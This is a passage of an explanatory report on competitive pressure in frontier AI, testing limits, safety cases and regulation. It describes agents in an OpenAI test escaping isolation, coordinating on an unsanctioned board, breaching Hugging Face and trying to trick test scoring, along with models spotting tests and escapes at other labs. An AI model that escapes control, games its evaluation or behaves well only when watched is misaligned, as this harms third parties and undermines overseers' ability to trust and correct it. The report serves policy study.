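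The danger also depends on µ, which measures how much skill matters relative to haste in deciding who wins. If µ rises from 2 to 5, the chance of disaster with five hostile, fully informed teams falls from 67% to 39%, because skimping on safety is less likely to change the winner. If µ is close to zero, the teams take almost no precautions.

These percentages only illustrate how the model works. It has a single finish line and one winner, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. The teams in the model take these risks even though a disaster is the worst outcome for them too, and they would take more if most of the harm fell on other people.

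Frontier AI development today has some of the features that make the race dangerous in the model. Several companies compete, and they can tell roughly where they stand from public test results. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is much less clear whether the race has a finish line.

### When cooperation is stable

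Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when rival developers could rely on each other to be careful. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their analysis, a developer does better by being careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here *p* is the probability the developer assigns to its rival being careful. The developer earns *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners.

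In the two-firm game described earlier, each firm got 5 if both were careful and 3 if both cut corners. If only one cut corners, it got 7 and the careful firm got 2. Cutting corners was therefore better whatever the rival did. Suppose that lawsuits or lost customers reduced the payoff for cutting corners alone from 7 to 4. A firm would then do better by being careful if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful too. If the payoff for being the only careful firm also rose from 2 to 2.5, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

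Cooperation is more stable when developers trust each other, gain a lot if everyone is careful, and would all suffer if everyone cut corners. It also helps if a developer loses little when a rival cheats and gains little by cheating itself. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small saving on safety could change who leads. Dealing with the same rivals repeatedly makes it easier, because a developer that cheats can expect retaliation. But retaliation depends on recognising cheating, which is difficult if developers disagree about how much testing is enough.

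Askell and colleagues recommend that companies be open about their intentions and actions, while Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous. The two are compatible, because a developer could let outsiders check its precautions without revealing how powerful its next model will be.

Drug companies also benefit from being first, yet they do not seem to race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Self-regulation has worked in some industries too. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and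 impose sanctions.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be worth much in AI, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. In that case, developers would have less reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues also point out that a company might cut corners unintentionally, because it didn't foresee the consequences of spending little on safety.

### What developers have done

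In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, when they had previously had months. Less time does not necessarily mean worse testing, and OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

It is easier to show that a safety document was late, because anyone can compare the dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model's tests and risks, about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model and considered the release experimental. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card the following month. These delays left users with less information than they should have had, but don't prove that either company skipped tests.

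Two companies have also weakened written commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards its models need. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

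These changes are good evidence of competitive pressure, because both companies linked their own standards to what their rivals do. They are weaker evidence about what precautions the companies actually take. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily delayed a training run nine months after dropping its promise.

Independent ratings of AI companies' safety practices have been poor. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control much more powerful AI. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and its reviewers relied heavily on what companies disclosed, so a secretive company could score worse than its precautions deserved.

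Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", though he did not describe a specific lapse. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, including Amodei, have signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow frontier development.

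Other staff have spoken anonymously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their internal models, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026). These reports are evidence of fear inside the companies, but not of skipped precautions, and the companies had not released those models.

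### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in computing environments that it had tried to isolate from the internet and from each other. Without being told to, the agents escaped and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents' written reasoning suggests that they most often joined to learn how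 the test's scoring system worked so that they could trick it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they had agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so their findings on the agents' behaviour do not show whether OpenAI had spent too little on preventing it.

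The main evidence on that question is OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company has an interest in defending itself, so its admissions are more credible than its excuses. It ran these tests without the safeguards that protect its customers. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had software for monitoring its models' reasoning, but did not use it on these tests.

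There had also been an earlier warning in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related system failure in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed within days.

Other evidence points to ignorance. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. The company had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and internal use, which it considered riskier. In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that tests had missed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, and that the company had paused staff access to it. Outside experts had not foreseen everything either, and one of the investigators wrote an essay called *The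 Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved the system using what it learned from the attack, so we can't assume the older version would have worked as well.

The incident probably shows both underinvestment and ignorance. OpenAI didn't know about the software flaws, but one of its teams did know that agents were reaching the internet, and passing that warning to the right people would have taken very little effort. Monitoring is more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI therefore saved money by not monitoring the tests, although there is no public evidence that this was its reason. California has made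 more serious allegations in its lawsuit but has not yet proved them.

OpenAI's safeguards were stronger where a failure would have affected its customers than in tests where the main victim turned out to be another company. The externality argument predicts this difference, but it could also have an innocent explanation, since testers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

Other developers have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models escaped from test environments at Anthropic and Meta too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.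 Because the incidents involve several companies, they could mean that the whole industry spends too little on control, or that nobody yet knows how to control these agents reliably.

### Developers that held back

Developers also gave up time and money for safety in 2026. After the incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI had also found that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks, and the company's Preparedness Framework required a pause at that level. This voluntary commitment seems to have influenced what the company did.

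Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. Product work and most research continued during the pause, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

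Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview in the spring. In November it announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

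Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished training other models and would have used its computers for later stages of development anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic may be able to settle the question.

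Information about spending on safety is similarly incomplete. The staff transfers at Anthropic and the cost of monitoring at OpenAI are substantial, but they don't show how much either company spends on safety in total, or how that compares with its spending on making models more capable. Companies' promises are not reliable evidence of what they spend either. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very advanced AI. Fortune reported the next year, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this research never received it.

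Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". He says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He believes customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible for businesses that build products on a model, because they lose money if it fails or leaks their data. They have much less reason to pay for precautions against attacks on other people. A reputation for caution is also not necessarily bad for business. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record.

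### How much can one company achieve alone?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimated postponement is at most about 7% as long as the delay itself, in large part because Anthropic's other research continues during that time.

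Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more, because if developers kept up the delay while AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Lifland believes making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so restraint by one company, or even one country, would not be enough. His group wants governments to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

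If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its model from theft, the delay could have a large benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. The estimate also suggests that a company that pauses for six weeks might lose less than six weeks of its lead, which would make it easier for rivals to show the same restraint. But even a short delay in capabilities could be expensive if customers switched to a competitor in the meantime.

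In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and that common limits on the pace of progress would require industry-wide coordination. Some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed a joint pause with rival developers, although agreement may be hard to reach. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition as a source of progress and choice, and a way to stop power from becoming too concentrated.

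### Which causes are documented?

Competition is the best-documented pressure on AI developers. The heads of two leading companies have discussed slowing down together, and both companies have cited rivals' behaviour when loosening their commitments. The claim that competition caused any particular lapse, including those before the Hugging Face attack, is still an inference.

There is also direct evidence that developers misjudge risks. OpenAI has described failures that its tests missed and a warning that did not reach the right people. Outsiders have also been harmed, though Amodei considers the economic damage from the attack minimal. The claim that developers take less care because others would bear the harm is still an inference from economic theory.

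The evidence is weakest for short-term thinking by managers. Nothing public shows that an AI company has cut safety spending to meet a financial target. Anthropic became a listed company only in November 2026, so it has just begun to face the investor pressure that accompanied higher injury rates in other industries.

Internal records could provide stronger evidence of pressure to cut corners, as Boeing's contract with Southwest did for the 737 MAX. The equivalent for AI would be a record of managers refusing a request for more testing because a competitor was about to release a model. California's lawsuit may reveal whether OpenAI has any such records.

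## How far do these systems fit advanced AI?

The FDA's power to refuse a drug works only under certain conditions, which Carpenter and Ezell set out. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the firm responsible for it, and tests must be able to measure the product's risks. The regulator must also be able to see when firms develop and test products, and to stop anyone who tries to avoid the process. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met these conditions, but thought that new policies or changes in the industry might eventually help it meet them.

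### Identifying the product

Because a drug stays the same molecule from the trial to the pharmacy, the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. The law also defines categories such as the "investigational new drug", so a company knows when it needs permission.

Governments have mostly defined frontier AI by the amount of computing used in training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A 2023 US order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. These thresholds are easy to apply, but computing is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after a little over three years a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ calculations.

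A model can also change after release, because its developer and some of its customers can train it further or connect it to new tools. Any of these changes might make it more dangerous. The FAA has a similar problem with modified aircraft, but the 737 MAX was only the 12th variant in 50 years, whereas a developer may update an AI model several times in one year. A regulator that required a new approval for every change would soon have a long queue, but if it never required one, its approval would soon apply to a version that hardly anyone still used.

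Google's release of an updated Deep Think model in 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as new. Google had promised new risk tests whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier risk tests still applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on the newer model.

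A rule based on measured ability would avoid arguments about which underlying model a system uses. Almost any such rule would require new tests after a jump from 31% to 85%. But scores on abstract puzzles are a poor measure of danger, so a regulator would do better to track abilities such as breaking into computers.

Frontier models are also hard to assess because they have so many uses. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition and weighs its benefits and harms for patients who have it. Nobody can weigh benefits and harms in the same way for a model that drafts contracts, tutors children and finds flaws in software. Even a single ability can be both useful and dangerous, since finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. One answer is to control who gets access, as prescription rules do for drugs and as Anthropic did when it first shared Mythos only with selected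 organizations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that existing thresholds guide what developers do as models become more capable, but offer little guidance on who may use them.

### Identifying the firms

Every new drug has a sponsor, the company that submits the application and answers to the FDA, even if someone else discovered the molecule. Frontier AI developers are about as easy to identify. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That is only a rough guide to the number of frontier developers, because some may not have published a policy and not every company with a policy is necessarily at the frontier. But a regulator could oversee even several times as many firms.

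Far more companies build products on these models than develop them. These companies make decisions that affect safety, such as which tools a model can use and how closely to monitor it, but they often know less than the developer about how the model works. In medicine, licensed doctors stand between the manufacturer and the patient. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI has only the beginnings of such a profession. A regulator could realistically approve the work of a dozen developers, but it would have to rely on general rules and spot checks for everyone else.

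### Harm before release

An unreleased AI model can be dangerous to outsiders because thieves might steal it or it might escape from a test, whereas a drug that fails in trials usually stays on the shelf and does little harm. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. Some models may never reach the public. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses a model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the company may be keeping for its own use.

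Regulators could therefore start earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favours making developers argue, before they start developing a model, that it will be safe to release.

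Developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do, so nobody can yet make that argument. Before training, a regulator could usefully check how the company will protect the model from theft and isolate its tests, and what results would make it stop. The FDA does something similar when it reviews the plan for a drug's first human trials. The model's abilities would need a separate check during or after training.

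### What a clean test proves

Drug regulators know where to look for most dangers. For example, they know that many drugs damage the liver, how to measure the damage and what it does to patients. The dangers of AI are less familiar. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish cases where people can list the possible harms but cannot estimate how likely they are from cases where people cannot complete the list. They compare AI testing to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

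Some AI risks have become easier to measure since 2024. For example, testers can build a simulated computer network and see whether a model breaks into it. But even when testers know which failure to look for, they need a great many trials to show that it is rare.

Suppose a model fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000. So if a model passes all 3,000 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails no more than about once in 1,000 trials. In general, passing all n trials puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n with the same confidence, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials.

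The table shows how often a model would get a clean result despite having the failure rate on the left.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 3,000 trials | 100,000 trials | 3 million trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 5% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 74% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% | 5% |

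The 520-trial column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight such sets, the largest with 2,100 items. Most were big enough to detect a failure that happens once in 100 trials, but none could reliably detect one that happens once in 1,000. Kaur concludes that safety tests are still useful because they give good evidence about common failures, though very little about rare ones.

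Drug trials have the same limitation. The FDA can accept this because a rare side effect harms people one at a time, and doctors can report the first cases. A single AI failure that helped someone make a biological weapon could kill thousands of people before anyone could respond.

AI testers can repeat a trial without risking anyone's health, which is a big advantage. If each trial were a short question that cost one cent to ask and mark, 3 million trials would cost $30,000. If each were a long task costing $10, the total would be $30 million, which a leading developer could still afford. For short questions, then, the main obstacle is making sure the trials are independent and resemble real use, rather than running enough of them.

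Software engineers reached a similar conclusion before modern AI. In 1990 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that nobody could show that complex software met aviation's one-in-a-billion target. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But longer tests made other doubts more important, such as whether engineers could trust the simulation and the method of deciding which results counted as failures.

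### Why AI trials are rarely independent or representative

Test writers often produce many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds little information. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found signs of such clustering in every benchmark it examined. Kaur gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test with 3,000 requests then provides only as much information as about 880 independent ones, so if the model never fails, the test rules out failure rates above roughly 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 1,000.

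Models can also give different answers to the same request. If a model answers a dangerous question safely 19 times out of 20, a tester who asks once will usually miss the problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that requests that caused only occasional failures looked the same as completely safe ones when testers sampled few answers.

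Test requests may not resemble what people ask. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. Ordinary conversations are a poor guide to what attackers do, though, and researchers have no large public collection of real attacks for comparison. Developers may also train models, deliberately or not, on the questions in published tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* says researchers have documented this contamination and manipulation of public rankings.

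A drug's side effects don't change in response to a trial, but a criminal who wants to misuse an AI model can keep trying different requests until one works. If a model's safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 3,000 attempts raise that to 95%. The attacker can then tell others what worked. A company that hosts the model can make this harder by detecting repeated attempts and closing the account.

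Testers can imitate attackers instead of working from a fixed list. Kaur shows that this can be far more informative, provided the attack works much better on dangerous models than on acceptable ones. Suppose a team of experts can get harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails with a particular model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean results to give as much evidence. But if the team also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers can estimate the 90% figure by trying their methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Companies often have such models, but Kaur finds that they almost never report the results.

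**Recognising tests.** The most awkward possibility is that a model behaves well because it can tell that someone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to do this, but an AI model might learn to do it without anyone intending it. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them. Only 300 of 3,000 trials would then show how it behaves when it detects no test, and testers wouldn't know which 300. If they saw no failures, they could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100 for that behaviour. Running more tests of the same kind would not help if the model could recognise all of them.

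These weaknesses mostly make it harder to show that a model is safe. If testers can repeatedly get a model to produce a working cyberattack, they have shown that it has that capability, even if their method was unrepresentative. A regulator can therefore be more confident in refusing a model than in approving one. Littlewood and Strigini say that when testing cannot show that software is safe enough, society can refuse to use it, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding target. They regard the last of these as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding.

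### Safety cases

When nobody can measure how often a system will fail, a regulator can instead ask the firm for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Critics can then challenge each step of the argument. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965, and regulations of 1992 applied it to offshore energy installations. The global regulation on automated driving also requires a safety case.

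An AI developer might claim that offering a model on its website will not lead to a major cyberattack. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary skill, that safeguards would block dangerous requests, and that staff would notice an attack in time to stop it. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as test results, security audits or the monitoring system's record. Like the three aircraft sensors described earlier, these arguments offer much less protection if a single mistake could defeat them all. If the model can hide its abilities, it may appear unskilled in tests and also escape the monitors.

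Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic understanding of its own situation to do this, and it used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) praised the clarity of the argument but found serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the case covered only the model or also the tools and memory that staff might connect to it. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to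 release the model or was only a research exercise.

They also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident involved deception. Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm, but CrowdStrike's error cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. A model with access to important systems might therefore do severe damage through one change that nobody checked properly.

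Six people spent about one day a week for three months on the review, which is very little effort compared with building a frontier model. The review relied almost entirely on what DeepMind had published. Outside reviewers with more access could presumably have settled some of the questions about definitions and scope in an afternoon.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a more basic criticism, which is that AI developers have mostly used safety cases to justify a finished model by showing that tests found no dangerous behaviour. In established industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of a project and update it until the system goes out of use. They record each hazard, what they did to remove or reduce it, and who accepted the remaining risk. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and testing is only one part of the argument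 for its safety. Some AI researchers have replied that writing safety cases encourages a company to defend a conclusion when it should be collecting evidence. That is a danger if the company starts writing only when it wants to release the model.

British regulators usually expect firms to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A firm must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. This rule requires somewhat more care than the efficient level in the economic model described earlier. An AI developer following it would have to explain which further precautions it considered and why it rejected them, so a list of test results would not be enough.

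A safety case can also reach the right conclusion for poor reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6. It found that Anthropic's report relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic called the pilot version it published in 2025 a "risk report" to make clear that it was not claiming to have achieved any particular level of safety.

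Safety cases suit AI better than a fixed pass mark because they can combine different kinds of evidence and show where the argument is weak. But they need reviewers who understand the technology and can reject a bad argument. The FAA accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, and reviewers of an AI safety case could likewise accept an assumption that is plausible but wrong.

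### Seeing the tests and the training

A drug trial is hard to run in secret because the company has to register the drug with the FDA, and hospitals, doctors and statisticians all take part. An AI company can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone. If it ran ten tests and published the best three, outsiders might never know about the other seven. Kaur suggests that developers register their tests in advance, including what they will measure and which results would change their plans. Banks already make routine disclosures of this sort, giving regulators hundreds of figures every quarter.

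What outsiders see of AI testing still depends largely on the company. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But according to thezvi, the trust that could have requested an outside review had not done so when Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report.

Training a frontier model is easier to detect. Carpenter and Ezell explain that it takes so much computing power that developers use large data centres, where the owner, or a regulator with access to the owner's records, could notice a big training run. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes proposals to control advanced chips much as governments control the material for nuclear weapons. Chips are a valuable place to check because software itself is much harder to find than uranium. Checking them would not reveal what a developer was training or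 how safely, but a regulator would learn whom to ask. These checks would be less useful for catching someone who modifies an existing model, since that takes far less computing power.

### Withdrawing a model, and why open weights are different

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone almost at once, which is harder to do with aircraft or drugs. Fable 5, for example, was suspended in mid-2026. *The Watchtower Imperative* describes a rapid cycle of deployment, suspension and redeployment around that time, but says no independent evaluator was in a position to challenge the decisions. The company can also see how people use the model, and can restrict one dangerous ability without removing the others. But withdrawal can't undo harm that has already happened, and a sudden withdrawal would hurt businesses that rely on the model.

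None of this works once a developer publishes a model's parameters. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy them at almost no cost, remove the safeguards by training the model further, and run it where the developer cannot monitor it. A regulator could fine the developer or order it to take down the files, but neither would affect the existing copies. Drug regulators face a mild version of this problem. People can grow their own cannabis, but most medicines are difficult to make, and patients usually get them from licensed pharmacies, often with help from insurers that pay only for approved products.

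Regulators would still have some influence over open-weight models. The largest ones need expensive computers to run, so many users rent access from hosting companies, which a regulator could require to monitor for misuse. Monitoring would not stop a well-funded criminal group or someone using a smaller model at home. Researchers are also developing ways to make models harder to retrain for harmful purposes, but Carpenter and Ezell treat how far these can help as an open question. A foreign developer could also publish a model that a domestic developer was not allowed to publish.

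Open weights also make some kinds of oversight easier, because independent researchers can examine the model without its developer's permission. That is a good reason not to treat all open models as dangerous. But for the most capable ones, the last reliable chance to prevent misuse is before publication, so testers should assume at that stage that someone will remove the safeguards, and assess what the model could do without them.

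### Which tools transfer?

The table compares frontier AI with the three industries described earlier.

| | Aviation | Medicines | Cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product** | A design, the factory that builds it and each aircraft | A fixed molecule for stated uses | A model built to published standards | A model with many uses, which its developer and others can alter |
| **Measurable harm** | Failure rates of parts, crashes and near misses | Side effects in trials and in later reports | Crash tests, defects and road deaths | Some dangerous abilities and common failures, but not rare catastrophes |
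| **Timing of checks** | Before production, before each aircraft flies and in service | Before human trials, before sale and afterwards | Mostly after sale in the US, before sale in the EU | Needed during training and internal use as well as before and after release |
| **Reversibility** | Regulators can ground a fleet | Regulators can withdraw a drug, but patients may already have taken it | Recalls miss many cars, though software updates reach more | Fast for hosted models, impossible for copies of open weights |
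| **Enforcement** | Few manufacturers, and aircraft are hard to hide | Registered trials and licensed sellers | Fines and recalls for known manufacturers | Few leading developers and large data centres, but many people who modify and use models |

Incident reporting would need little adaptation for AI. Developers could report escapes and near misses as pilots do, and other developers could learn from them before the same thing happened in their own tests. Inspection also suits AI because the industry has few leading firms. It suits security and monitoring particularly well, since an inspector can check these without predicting what a model will do. The power to suspend a hosted model would work better than the power to ground aircraft, because the company can act immediately and often restrict only part of the service.

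Drug companies have an incentive to behave well because they will need the regulator's trust for their next application. The same incentive could work for AI. Frontier developers release new models often, so a company caught hiding a bad result would soon need that trust again.

Type certification needs more redesign. Regulators would have to specify which tools and uses an approval covers, and which changes or test results would end it. Self-certification against a published list of tests would work poorly for the most serious dangers, because developers could train their models to pass. The regulator would need to keep some tests secret and change them regularly. Regulators can learn from how clinical trials register tests in advance and report every result, but they cannot simply apply the trials' statistical standards to harms that are rare, deliberate or unlike anything seen before.

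Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that governments commonly set this limit for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and food, whereas AI companies have largely set their own. A government could set the limits for AI before it had tests good enough to enforce them precisely. Safety cases would then at least have a definite claim to prove, which DeepMind's lacked.

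Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could begin with lighter rules and learn from them. The FDA could seize dangerous drugs for decades before it gained the power to refuse them approval, and its testing standards developed along with medical science. But more than 100 people died from a single poisonous medicine during that history, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI risks might not give regulators the same chance to learn.

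How far these systems fit advanced AI may depend on how easily a developer could reverse the decision to release a model. If the company can monitor a hosted model and withdraw it before it does much harm, a regulator can reasonably accept weaker evidence before release. If the harm could be sudden and very large, or the company plans to publish the model's parameters, the regulator has to have strong evidence before release.

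## What rules bind AI developers now, and what has been proposed?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to get a regulator's approval before releasing them. The laws enacted as of December 2026 mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Politicians and AI companies proposed much stronger rules during 2026, but none has become law.

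### State laws

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also requires transparency reports and protects whistleblowers.

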